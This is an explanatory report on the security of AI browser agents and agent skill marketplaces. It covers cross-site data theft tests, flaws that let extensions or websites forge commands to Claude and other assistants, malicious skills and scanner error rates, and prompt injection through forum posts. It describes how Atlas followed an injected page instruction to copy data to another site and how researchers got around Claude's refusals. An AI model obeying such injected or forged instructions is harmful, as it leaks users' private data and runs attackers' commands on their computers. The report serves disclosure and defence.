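| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Atlas without Agent Mode | No | Only through chat memory | After permission to switch modes | With permission |
| Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No |
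| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI mode | No | No | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

Atlas in Agent Mode, Gemini, Claude and Comet read frames from other sites and could also type into pages, the two abilities needed to steal data from one site and send it to another. Copilot read tabs from other sites freely but could not type into them, so it had no obvious way to send the data out through a page.

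The designs behind these results differed greatly. Firefox's agent received page content only when the user clicked a summarise button, which put the outer page's text, but nothing from its frames, into a visible prompt. Claude worked through an extension with access to every site, and was the only product that ran new JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, when the researchers asked. Claude and Atlas in Agent Mode also read text in password fields, which the user sees only as dots.

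A "no" in the table can mean that the model refused to do something the product's design allowed. For the last column, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked each agent to do whatever the page instructed, and models including Claude declined. They point out that a more sophisticated injection might have worked. They have similar doubts about Google's Agent Origin Sets, which aim to limit Gemini to sites related to its task, because they could not tell how Chrome decides which sites are related.

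The only successful theft was against Atlas in Agent Mode. When asked to summarise a page, Atlas followed a simplified injection and entered content from one site into a form controlled by another. The attack worked both when the outer page took data from a frame and when a frame took data from the outer page. The second case is more worrying because the frame could be a malicious advertisement. The first is harder to exploit because many sensitive sites now block other sites from framing them or do not receive the user's cookies when framed.

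This demonstration shows that an agent could bypass the same-origin policy in a product people were using. It does not give an attack success rate, because the researchers used their own test pages and were not trying to develop realistic injections. For Gemini, Claude and Comet, they showed only that the agents had the access needed for such an attack. Claude did alter an outer page on instructions from an embedded frame, but only after the user confirmed the action.

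Roesner and Kohlbrenner also identified a slower way for data to cross between sites. Atlas, Gemini and Comet could draw on earlier chats while the user was visiting a different site. If an agent had summarised a fake bank page that listed a false phone number, it might later give that number as the bank's real one, even if the page contained no instructions to the agent.

The researchers reported their findings to all the vendors more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged them. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack, and Anthropic had not replied by publication. On the study's website, Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly caution against using Claude in Chrome because it can add code to pages. Their simple injection did not work on Claude, so the warning is about how much damage a successful attack could do.

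### Trail of Bits' four trust zones

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* offers a more general way to follow data through these products. It divides them into four trust zones:

- The chat context holds the conversation and the agent's working state.
- Third-party servers include those that run the model.
- Browsing origins are the websites that hold the user's private data, each of which should stay separate from the others.
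- The external network is the wider internet, including pages controlled by attackers.

Problems arise when data crosses between zones without adequate checks. Trail of Bits identifies four kinds of crossing. Hostile text can enter the chat, private website data can enter the chat, chat data can change a website or the user's browser history, and chat data can leave in an outside request.

In the bank example, the recipe page's instruction enters the chat from the external network. The balance enters from the bank's origin and leaves through the comment form. Blocking any one of these crossings would stop the theft. The user also loses some privacy without an attacker, because the bank page's text has to reach the vendor's servers before a model running there can use it. OpenAI says it keeps no separate complete record of the extension's actions in Chrome, but it stores page text and screenshots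 that become part of a Codex conversation.

Trail of Bits tested several agentic browsers and found that they automatically reused the user's cookies for the agent's requests. The researchers took data from services where the user was signed in and inferred a user's location from personalised search results. They also had an agent silently log the user in to an account the attacker controlled, where the user might enter private information. The vendors declined coordinated disclosure, so Trail of Bits did not name the products. The results show the weakness existed in more than one design, but readers cannot use them to judge a particular product today.

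As a quick improvement, Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's sessions. Its longer-term proposal extends the same-origin policy to the chat. If the chat contains content from one origin, the agent may send requests only to that origin. If it contains content from several, the agent may send none, because nobody can tell which source influenced the model. This would stop the recipe site from getting the balance, but it would also stop ChatGPT from filling in the comparison sheet.

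### Products that have changed since the tests

OpenAI has retired Atlas, the only product in which Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated a complete theft. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026 and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and Chrome extension. Atlas no longer receives updates, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*.

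Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran their tests before the Codex extension launched, so their result for Atlas does not show how Codex would respond to the same attack. But the extension has the debugger permission, which lets it run code in pages, so their concern about Claude's powers applies to it too. OpenAI has also widened access to tabs. In the study, Atlas in Agent Mode could not read a second tab. Rijo reported that on 15 October, OpenAI updated its ChatGPT extension so that Chat mode can gather information across open tabs and Work mode can control them.

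Claude in Chrome has also changed since the researchers tested it in a mode called "Act without asking", which Anthropic has renamed "Skip all approvals". The newer side panel starts in automatic mode, and Anthropic has strengthened its defences against injections. These changes make Claude less likely to follow instructions on a hostile page, but the extension still has the debugger permission and can work with every tab in its group at once. Whether one site's data stays within that site still depends largely on the model and the classifier.

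## When other software gives the agent orders in the user's name

A browser agent usually gets its tasks from a side panel, a desktop app or the vendor's website. If the software that receives those tasks does not check who sent them, a malicious website or another browser extension can also submit one. The agent cannot distinguish this forged instruction from a real user request.

Four security companies disclosed five sets of such flaws in 2026. Koi found ShadowPrompt, LayerX found ClaudeBleed, and Forever Security found BragJack and ThisBash. Manifold Security found two more weaknesses that remained after Anthropic's first fixes for ClaudeBleed. All except ThisBash affected Claude in Chrome. ThisBash let a browser extension run commands on the user's computer.

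### Why training the model does not solve this

Anthropic trains Claude to resist instructions it finds in web pages, but an instruction that other software forges in the user's name reaches Claude through the same channel as the user's own requests. If an attacker's software uses that channel to ask for the user's recent emails, Claude has little reason to resist, because its job is to do what the user asks.

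Manifold got the same result with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Fable models because the fault was in the extension, according to the security news site The Hacker News (2026). By then Anthropic had limited outside requests to a set of prompts built into the extension, so Manifold used those, and a scanner looking for suspicious text would have found nothing wrong with them.

Researchers often call both problems prompt injection. Koi writes about injecting prompts into Claude, and Manifold classified its finding as indirect prompt injection. But the remedies differ. David C argued that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. A forged instruction, however, passes through ordinary software before it reaches the model, and that software can check the sender and reject the command.

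The model's judgement still helps a little. Claude consistently refused some of LayerX's requests, such as sharing an organisation's files with outsiders, and in the ThisBash test it hesitated to install unfamiliar software. The researchers got around both the refusals and the hesitation. Users often have good reasons to share a file or install a package, so a model that always refused would be much less useful.

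### What each attack needed and what it reached

| Disclosure | What the attacker needed | What the software wrongly accepted | What the attacker could reach | Reported or made public | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowPrompt | A user who visited a malicious website | Prompts from any address ending in claude.ai | Gmail, Google Drive, chat history and other signed-in accounts | Reported 26 December 2025 | Extension fixed 15 January 2026, supplier's component 19 February |
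| ClaudeBleed | Another extension able to run a script on claude.ai | Prompts from any script on claude.ai | Gmail, Google Drive and private code on GitHub | Reported 27 April 2026 | Partial fix 6 May |
| Manifold's findings | Another extension able to run a script on claude.ai | Clicks generated by software | Nine preset tasks, including ones that read email, a document and the calendar | Reported 21 May 2026 | None as of 14 July |
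| BragJack | An extension with two common permissions | Commands from a vendor's web page that the extension had altered | The AI agent in four products, local files in two, and the camera and microphone in one | Chrome flaw public in March 2026, the other four in September | Chrome in early January, Edge on 2 July |
| ThisBash | An extension able to run scripts on claude.ai, and a user with Dispatch turned on | Commands from any signed-in claude.ai session | Files and commands on the user's computer | Reported 14 May 2026 | Anthropic is retiring Dispatch in stages from 7 December |

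### Repairs to Claude in Chrome

ShadowPrompt began with a feature for new users that let Anthropic's website send the extension a sample task, which the extension passed straight to Claude. Koi found that the extension accepted such tasks from every address ending in claude.ai. One of these addresses hosted a component from Arkose Labs, which supplies puzzles for telling people from bots, and a flaw in that component let other websites run code at the trusted address.

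The attack therefore only required the user to visit a malicious page. In Koi's demonstration, the malicious site obtained a token that gave it persistent access to the user's Gmail, Drive and contacts. Closing Claude would not cancel the token, which makes the theft worse than the misuse of a single task.

Anthropic confirmed the report within a day and changed the extension on 15 January to accept messages only from claude.ai itself. It closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later, because people with older versions of the extension remained exposed until Arkose fixed its component. Koi praised Anthropic's response.

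The January repair reduced the number of trusted addresses, but an address does not identify the program using it. Other extensions can add scripts to a page, as ad blockers do, and Claude's extension treated messages from a script added to claude.ai as coming from the site itself. LayerX showed that another extension could use this to make Claude share a Drive file with an outsider, take private source code from GitHub and send emails. LayerX says its extension needed no special permissions. The Hacker News describes the requirement less dramatically, as the existing ability to run a script on claude.ai.

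Anthropic told LayerX on 28 April that the report duplicated an earlier one, and that a coming update would remove the part of the extension that accepted these messages. The update of 6 May kept that part but added requests for the user's approval. These requests did not help users who had turned approvals off, and LayerX found that an attacker could get around them even when approvals were on.

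Later changes in May stopped outsiders from writing their own prompts by making the extension accept only nine preset tasks. Three were practice tasks for new users, three operated DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, calendar, and latest Google document with its comments. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) points out that the changes restricted the tasks someone could request but not who could request them.

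Manifold found that another extension could still start any of the nine tasks, because Claude's extension did not distinguish a real click from one generated by software. In the default mode, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in that mode and 9.6 for users who had turned approvals off.

The preset list made the flaw much less useful to an attacker, who could no longer tell Claude to send the emails somewhere. Manifold showed that a false click loaded a task, but not that email reached an attacker. LayerX had also found that an outside extension could not see directly into the side panel where Claude works.

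Manifold also found that the side panel could open with approvals already off and show a warning only after the session had started. Only Claude's own extension could trigger this, so an attacker would need another flaw to exploit it. Anthropic closed the report, saying the extension used the setting only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended.

Anthropic closed the report about false clicks too, telling Manifold that the earlier ClaudeBleed report covered the underlying problem and "remains open pending a complete fix". But Anthropic had marked its internal report as resolved before 9 June. Manifold checked version 1.0.80 on 7 July and found the relevant code unchanged. The Hacker News examined the same version itself, confirmed both weaknesses, and reported no patch as of 14 July. Anthropic has since moved the extension out of beta, but that alone does not show that it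 has fixed either weakness.

Manifold says one line of code would reject false clicks. LayerX recommends a broader change, in which the extension would verify the sender of each message and tie each approval to one specific action. The broader change would be safer, because after Anthropic blocked one way of sending forged instructions, Manifold found another.

### BragJack and browsers with built-in assistants

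BragJack showed that the problem affected Google's Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft's Edge and Opera Neon, as well as Anthropic's Claude in Chrome. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) describes the design these products share. One part of the assistant runs inside the browser, where it can see the screen, open files or take actions. The other part runs on the vendor's servers and sends commands to the browser part, which accepts them only from a particular web page, such as gemini.google.com for Chrome.

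Forever Security's extension altered that page and used it to send its own commands. It needed two common extension permissions, one to change web pages and one to change the browser's network traffic. The commands appeared to come from the vendor, so this forgery was broader than copying a user's request.

| Product | Control of the AI agent | Other access | Payment to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
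| Chrome | No | Local files, camera, microphone, screenshots and browser profile | $7,000 |
| Comet | Yes | Local files, screenshots, browser profile and browsing history | $7,000 |
| Edge | Yes | None listed | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Yes | None listed | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | None listed | $600 |

In the Chrome result, the extension used the powers that Google had given to the part of the assistant inside the browser. It did not control the agent, so better judgement by the model would not have prevented this. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that a highly privileged assistant could let attackers issue commands to the core of the browser.

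Google fixed Chrome in early January 2026, two months before the details became public. Microsoft fixed Edge on 2 July. Both flaws have entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, with severity scores of 8.8 for Chrome and 4.2 for Edge. The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude have no such entries and rest on Forever Security's own account. All five were demonstrations, with no known attacks on real users.

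### ThisBash, from the browser to the desktop

Dispatch lets a user send Claude a task from a phone to do on a home or work computer. Anthropic says Dispatch divides the work into separate Cowork or Claude Code sessions, which can run commands. According to Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*, Dispatch can also use the computer's files, connectors, plugins and apps. The computer must be awake with the Claude desktop app open.

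*ThisBash Escape*, by Weizman of Forever Security, reports that Dispatch also accepted commands from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai. The website showed no link to Dispatch, but a browser extension able to run scripts there could reach it and give the desktop agent instructions as though they came from the user. In Weizman's test, the agent installed a package that opened the Calculator app, but an attacker could have used the same access to steal files or install a backdoor, within the limits of Claude's permissions on the computer.

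Dispatch treated a signed-in claude.ai session as evidence that the user had just asked for a command to run on their computer, when the session showed only that someone had logged in at some point. The extension therefore did not have to break out of the browser.

Requiring approval did not make up for this mistake. According to Anthropic, Dispatch forwards permission requests to the user and denies them if nobody answers within ten minutes. In Weizman's test, the requests appeared in the web session that the extension controlled. The user would have been more likely to notice a request on another device, provided that the extension could not answer it there.

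Forever Security reported the flaw on 14 May. Five days later, Anthropic accepted the report as valid but closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had already found internally, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic told the researchers that it aimed to retire Dispatch by the end of the month. Dispatch was still running in early November, and Weizman wrote that the flaw would remain exploitable until Anthropic retired the feature.

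### Dispatch's retirement

Anthropic emailed users on 30 November to say it would shut Dispatch down in stages from 7 December, according to *Anthropic tue Claude Dispatch, son agent piloté depuis le smartphone* (Baba Aissa, 2026). As of 5 December, the shutdown had not begun. *Claude Dispatch migrieren* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that each account has its own closing date and that its owner sees a notice seven days beforehand. Dispatch works as before until the closing date.

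After it, Dispatch disappears from the desktop app and the website, and users can no longer send Dispatch messages or pair a new phone. That removes the route Weizman tested, but Anthropic is keeping other features that connect the web or a phone to an agent on the user's computer. For programming work, Januschewsky recommends switching to Claude Code's Remote Control, which lets a user steer a session on their computer from a phone.

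Weizman says that Remote Control and Cowork sessions allow the same attack. The Hacker News notes that the write-up includes no test of either, so the evidence for them is much weaker than for Dispatch. But the general design is still spreading. In November, Anthropic's *Release notes* announced a beta of computer use for Team and Enterprise plans, which users can start from Claude on the web if they have turned on "Computer access". Whether this is safer than Dispatch depends on what Claude's desktop software checks before it accepts a command from the website.

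### Whether a malicious extension could already do this

A malicious extension with access to every site could read email and send messages without an AI agent, so it's fair to ask how much a forged instruction adds. Weizman agrees that such an extension is already a serious compromise, but argues that permission to interact with a website should not include permission to run commands on the computer.

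ThisBash is the best evidence for that argument. Chrome does not normally let an extension run commands on the computer, but Dispatch gave the extension an agent that could. The flaws in Chrome and Comet also gave the extension access to local files and, in Chrome, to the camera and microphone. Users who install an ad blocker might expect it to see the pages they visit, but they have no reason to expect it to turn on the camera.

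The objection is stronger where the agent works only inside the browser. An extension that already has access to Gmail gains little from getting Claude to read the same inbox. Using Claude might save the extension's developer some work, because Claude can navigate an unfamiliar website. Malwarebytes adds that the user might see only what looks like normal activity by Claude.

An extension with access only to claude.ai could use Claude to reach Gmail, Drive and GitHub. LayerX argues that an extension with no special permissions is also likely to pass a store's review. ShadowPrompt didn't need a malicious extension, only a website.

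A forged instruction could also reach a computer where the attacker has installed nothing. If someone used the same personal Claude account on a home computer and a work laptop, with Dispatch on, an extension in the home browser could send commands to the laptop. Forever Security says it has seen personal accounts with cross-device Dispatch turned on at its customers' workplaces. It ran its test with the browser and the desktop app on one computer, so it has not demonstrated the attack between two computers.

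## How plugins, skills and marketplaces widen an agent's permissions

Users install plugins and skills so that the agent will follow the instructions and use the tools they contain. A package's author therefore doesn't need to forge an instruction and get it to the agent through a channel meant for someone else. Each package lets a stranger direct an agent that may already have access to the user's files, apps and accounts.

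### What a plugin contains

Suppose a company wants its agent to summarise new notes in the customer database, one of the sample tasks in OpenAI's *Package your plugin*. A plugin for this could contain:

- a manifest, which gives the plugin's name, version and description and is the only part every plugin must have
- a skill, with written instructions on which notes to read and how to summarise them
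- the address of an MCP server, which offers the agent tools for fetching the notes
- sign-in settings, which specify how to connect the user's database account to that server
- hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session.

The MCP server gives the agent access to something it could not reach before, and the sign-in can limit that access. For example, if the plugin requests only permission to read documents, the database can reject anything else. The skill adds no access, but its instructions influence how the agent uses all the access it already has, and the sign-in does not limit those instructions.

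OpenAI is strictest about hooks. It does not allow plugins with hooks in its public directory. If a user installs such a plugin by hand, Codex skips the hooks until the user has reviewed and trusted them.

### Who can publish and who checks

A developer submits a plugin to OpenAI for review to get it into the public directory that ChatGPT and Codex share. Any MCP server in the plugin must normally run at a public web address rather than on the user's computer. The developer therefore keeps control of the server and could change how its tools work after the review.

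A local marketplace is a catalogue file, kept in a project folder or the user's home folder, that lists plugins and where to fetch them. OpenAI intends these catalogues for testing and private distribution. Anyone who can edit the file can add a plugin and mark it for installation by default. Codex applies a project's own plugin settings only if the user has marked the project as trusted.

When a user installs a plugin from a local marketplace, the desktop app copies it and runs the copy. The user signs in to any connected service during installation or at first use. Afterwards, the user can turn off a server, allow only some of its tools or require approval for particular ones.

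ClawHub, the public registry for the agent program OpenClaw, is much more open. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a check before listing, in which three scanners examine each skill and a language model then judges it clean, suspicious or malicious. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners. But *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found no mention in ClawHub's documentation of a mandatory review before publication. Both accounts could be right if the check labels skills without always blocking them. On 31 May 2026, ClawHub's public skills included 206 that its own review had judged malicious and 25,504 it had judged suspicious.

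| Source | Who can publish | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public directory | Developers who submit a plugin to OpenAI | OpenAI's review, with no hooks allowed |
| A company's ChatGPT workspace | The workspace's administrators | Up to the administrators |
| Local marketplace | Anyone who can edit the catalogue file | Up to whoever maintains the file |
| ClawHub | Anyone with a GitHub account | Automated scans and a model's verdict |
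| skills.sh | Anyone, without logging in | Automated scans by outside companies |

The last row is from *Context Matters*, in which Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) studied how several marketplaces distribute skills. The skills.sh site lists a skill once someone has installed it from GitHub with the site's tool, and it sends later users to the same GitHub address. If the original owner has since renamed their account, a stranger may be able to claim the address and replace the skill. The researchers found 121 skills exposed this way on skills.sh and another marketplace, SkillsDirectory. They told the marketplaces and reserved the account names so that nobody else could take them. ClawHub avoids this problem by storing its own copies.

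### Installing desktop control automatically

OpenClaw has a setting, off by default, that lets it install or re-enable Codex's desktop-control plugin before the agent starts work, without asking each time. OpenClaw uses only marketplaces already available to Codex, because adding a new one takes an explicit command from the owner or an administrator. It also does not override a user's decision to disable the plugin in Codex.

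A user who granted the two macOS permissions months ago might not notice that an OpenClaw agent can now operate the desktop, because the decision to install the plugin is made in a configuration file.

### Why a skill has the agent's powers

A skill is a folder containing a text file called SKILL.md and sometimes scripts or reference material. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent loads a skill in stages. At startup the model receives only the name and description of each installed skill. If a description seems to fit the user's request, the model reads the full instructions, and it may then open other files or run the scripts. It sees what a script prints but normally not the code.

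This process doesn't give the skill its own account or permissions. The agent follows the skill's instructions with whatever tools it has, and the scripts run with the same rights as the agent's other commands. Pandey and colleagues describe this as a grant of authority rather than privilege, because the skill's author can now influence how the agent uses its existing access. In Hardy's terms, the agent now serves the author as well as the user.

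*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a published calculator skill with a script that also gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer. The script did not have to break into anything, because the agent could already run commands. If an agent can also control the desktop, a skill's instructions can direct it to use any app the user has approved.

A skill's access depends on the harness that runs it. Li and colleagues point out that the same skill runs in a sandbox when a developer uses Claude through its API, but can run with the user's full permissions in Claude Code, where isolation is optional.

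Someone who installs a skill has seen its description and perhaps read its instructions, but the specification lets that one decision cover every later session and any changes the author makes afterwards. A skill can also affect sessions that never use it. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that altered the agent's settings so that each new session ran code from the attacker's server.

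OpenAI's original ChatGPT plugins, which it closed in April 2024, were much more restricted than skills. They ran on the provider's servers, could make only the requests listed in their manifests, and went through a mandatory review. They attracted few users, and making one required programming, whereas anyone who can write clear instructions can make a skill.

### What "allowed-tools" leaves out

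A skill's author can list tools under "allowed-tools" at the top of SKILL.md. The specification defines these as tools approved in advance, although the name suggests a limit. In Claude Code, listing a tool removes its confirmation prompt, and the agent can still use every tool that is not on the list. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, ignores the field.

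The list is also a poor description of what a skill can do. It has no entry for reading passwords or environment variables, the settings where programs often keep secret keys. If it includes a shell, which runs typed commands, that single entry covers most of what the user could do on the computer.

Pandey and colleagues compared these lists with the contents of the skills. Of the 6,061 listings whose headers they could read, 770 had a list. Of those lists, 457 omitted something the skill could do and 304 included something it did not need, with 157 having both faults. The other 166 matched the skill's contents.

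Phone apps tend to do the opposite and request more permissions than they need, because an app cannot use a permission it has not requested. A skill, however, can use a tool that its author did not list. Leaving out a tool misleads anyone reviewing the skill but keeps the permission prompts in place. Listing an unnecessary tool is riskier for the user, because it removes the prompt for that tool.

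### Approval rules that trust a tool's description

MCP servers have a similar weakness. A server's developer writes a description of each tool, which the model reads when deciding whether to use it. An approval rule might rely on that description too. Suppose the harness runs tools labelled read-only without asking the user, but asks before running tools that change data. If a tool that deletes customer records is labelled read-only, the harness will run it without asking.

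A label may be wrong because the developer is dishonest or forgot to update it. Koc and colleagues cite earlier research on attacks that used malicious descriptions or changed descriptions later. The figures for "allowed-tools" also suggest that unchecked declarations are often wrong.

A safer rule names each tool in the user's own settings. In Codex, a user can require approval for everything a plugin's server offers and then exempt one tool, such as search. This rule applies regardless of the tool's label, but the exemption is safe only if the search tool still does what it did when the user exempted it.

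### The ClawHavoc campaign

ClawHavoc was a campaign that distributed malware through ClawHub. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) dates its discovery to February 2026. Its skills looked like ordinary utilities, but their setup instructions tricked users into running malicious software. According to Koc and colleagues, the software included programs for stealing passwords and for controlling the computer remotely.

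Published counts of malicious skills differ widely. Koi audited 2,857 ClawHub skills and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious. It later raised the total to 824 as the marketplace grew.

Another company, Antiy, counted 1,184 skills. Guo and colleagues describe them as malicious skills that attackers uploaded to ClawHub in a coordinated campaign, but don't call the campaign ClawHavoc. Li and colleagues give the same figure for a campaign in February 2026. The two companies probably counted many of the same skills, so adding their totals would count those skills twice.

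At about the same time, the security company Snyk reported a much lower number, 76 confirmed malicious skills among 3,984, mostly from ClawHub (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026, *Technical Report*). Snyk counted only skills it had checked by hand, and it did not have time to check everything its scanner had flagged. Its total covers malicious skills whether or not they belonged to ClawHavoc.

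Copies inflate most of these counts. Attackers republished the same skill under new names and accounts, and Snyk counted each copy separately. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, but only 193 remained after Yang and colleagues removed the duplicates.

None of these figures measures how many people the malware harmed. Li and colleagues also cite a July 2026 campaign, with more than 1.7 million installations, that stole login keys from developers' computers and automated build servers. That is far more installations than one would expect from a few hundred listings, but some of them may not have harmed anyone. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that attackers can also inflate download counts.

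### How many skills are malicious

| Study | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills from two marketplaces, January 2026 | Harmful behaviour in a test run, with signs of intent on manual review | 157 |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 skills, mostly from ClawHub, February 2026 | Malicious content confirmed by hand | 76 |
| Guo and colleagues | ClawHub skills traced from public reports of malware | Skills that two researchers judged malicious | 703 |
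| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 listings from ClawHub and skillsmp, July and August 2026 | Automated verdicts of malicious or suspicious | 338 |

The results amount to 0.16% of Liu's sample, 1.9% of Beurer-Kellner's and 5.4% of Pandey's. The 703 found by Guo and colleagues can't be converted to a rate, because they searched specifically for malicious skills and for other skills by the same accounts.

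Liu and colleagues first searched all 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287. They ran each of these in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, for up to 60 seconds at a time, and recorded what it did. They found warning signs in 762 skills, and two researchers read those and judged 157 malicious. The team never ran the other 94,093 skills, so it could have missed malicious ones among them.

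The 157 may also include false positives. Yang and colleagues reviewed them again and judged only 95 malicious, which would lower the rate to about one in 1,000. They considered 34 benign and the other 28 either risky without hostile intent or impossible to judge. Liu and colleagues treat the marketplaces' removal of all 157 as confirmation, but a marketplace might remove a reported skill as a precaution.

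A few operators are responsible for many of these cases. Liu and colleagues attribute 54% of their 157 cases to one attacker who impersonated well-known brands. Two accounts published 81% of the 703 skills that Guo and colleagues collected, and 86% of the 703 used the same trick, requiring a fake extra program. Only 12 attacked the agent itself, for example by changing its goals, rather than using it to deliver ordinary malware.

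Pandey and colleagues' rate is the least certain. Their verdicts come from a scanner built and operated by Metano Labs, where three of the five authors work, and they have not published how often its warnings are correct. About a third of the listings with signs of a threat were openly published hacking tools, which some marketplaces might allow. The researchers read in full 140 randomly chosen listings that the scanner had rated benign and found no missed threats. With a sample that small, the scanner could still be missing threats in about 2% of such listings, or roughly 125 more malicious listings.

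### Skills that are vulnerable but not malicious

A vulnerable skill has an honest author, but someone else can exploit it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that regularly fetched new instructions from the site. The site's operator, or anyone who broke into the site, could have redirected every agent that used the skill. The researchers also found that 17.7% of ClawHub skills took in content from third parties, which could contain a prompt injection.

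Skills with security weaknesses are much more common than malicious ones. In the Snyk study, the scanner found at least one critical issue in 534 skills, while the researchers confirmed 76 skills as malicious. An earlier scan of 31,132 skills, cited by Yang and colleagues, found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them, but a vulnerable skill is not necessarily malicious.

Pandey and colleagues measured what each skill could do separately from whether it seemed hostile. Half of the 6,309 listings could run shell commands, and 13% could access passwords or keys. Of the 1,621 listings they rated as having high or critical exposure, 1,306 had a benign verdict. In 628 listings, the skill combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

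A skill that answers email needs all three of those abilities, so having them is not a sign that anything is wrong. Many skills also leave their abilities unused. In the test runs, only about one listing in 12 used a shell. But a successful prompt injection could do the most damage through skills with all three, and a review that looks only for hostile authors would approve them.

### How well marketplace scanners work

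Marketplaces warn users about a large share of their skills. In March 2026, ClawHub's own scanner flagged 42% of the skills that Holzbauer and colleagues examined. Yang and colleagues later found that NVIDIA's SkillSpector, one of the scanners ClawHub uses, recommended against installing 46% of the registry's skills.

Many of these warnings are probably false. Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged and had a language model compare each skill with the rest of its GitHub project. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The researchers left out ClawHub because its skills have no linked project to compare them with. Two reviewers checked 18 of the flagged projects by hand and judged them all benign. But a skill can fit its project well and still be harmful, so the share of flagged skills that are harmful could be higher than 0.52%.

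The scanners also rarely agree. Koc and colleagues compared three of them on 67,453 ClawHub skills. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 82% were flagged by only one, and all three flagged only 468 skills. The scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, flagged 73% of the skills that ClawHub judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 7%. SkillSpector did much better on the skills ClawHub judged suspicious, because it looks for risky instructions and excessive access rather than known malware. These comparisons use ClawHub's automated verdicts, which may be wrong.

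The best evidence on actual error rates comes from Yang and colleagues, who tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. Researchers had written most of these skills for earlier tests. The table shows each scanner's results with the language model that gave it its best overall score.

| Scanner | Language model | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% |
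| Cisco's skill-scanner | Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | GPT-5.4 | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skillscan-security | None | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| ClawHub's own rules | None | 92.6% | 0% |

The two scanners with the best-balanced results in the table both use a language model, but one of them, skill-vetter, is a community project that no marketplace in the study had adopted. ClawHub's rules missed almost all malicious skills, though ClawHub combines them with other scanners. Results also depend heavily on the model. With Qwen3.6 instead of GPT-5.4, SkillSpector flagged only 7% of benign skills but missed 31% of malicious ones.

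Even with skill-vetter's error rates, most warnings in a real marketplace would be false, because malicious skills are much rarer there than in the test. If 100 out of 10,000 skills were malicious, the scanner would catch 93 of them but also flag about 624 benign skills, so only about one warning in eight would be right.

Scan results can also vary between runs. When Yang and colleagues ran AI-Infra-Guard three times on the skills from Liu's study, its verdict changed for 64% of them. The samples collected in the wild were especially difficult to classify because the benign ones had looked malicious to the original researchers.

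Guo and colleagues showed that how well a scanner appears to work depends heavily on the test. VirusTotal missed 78% of the 3,944 malicious skills in their full collection, most of which they generated to cover many types of attack. It missed only 12% of the 703 real skills in the collection, because most of them delivered conventional malware. The most sensitive scanner they tested, from the software company Sentry, missed 1.6% of the full collection but flagged 23% of 4,000 popular skills that the researchers presumed benign.

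In Yang and colleagues' analysis, 36% of the findings behind false alarms concerned access to passwords, keys or local settings. One scanner, for example, blocked a telephone-call skill for sending its access key to the service that had issued it, which is how the skill logs in. When scanners that use language models missed a harmful skill, they had usually detected the harmful behaviour but rated it too low or dismissed it.

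Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address both faults. With GPT-5.4, the average number of false alarms on one set of 150 benign skills fell from 66 to 9. On a separate test not used in the redesign, the new version missed about 32 of 154 malicious skills, compared with 52 before.

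## How content on the screen turns into instructions

Unlike a malicious skill, a prompt injection doesn't have to be installed; the agent only has to read it. Suppose a user wants to install an unfamiliar program and asks an agent to follow the advice in a forum thread. Anyone can reply to the thread, and an attacker has written that the installation first requires a command, which actually deletes the computer's security settings. The agent reads the thread, adds the command to its plan and runs it. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) includes hundreds of tests built around scenarios like this one.

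### The stages of an attack

The attacker first has to place text where the agent will look. Liao and colleagues assume an attacker who can write only where websites normally accept text, such as forum comments, chat messages and shared files. The attack fails if the site removes the comment or the agent never opens the thread. The attacker also has to guess from the page what the user will ask for. For example, an agent reading about a program is probably there to install it. However, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) warns that hostile text in an assistant's data or tools may take effect without any input from the user.

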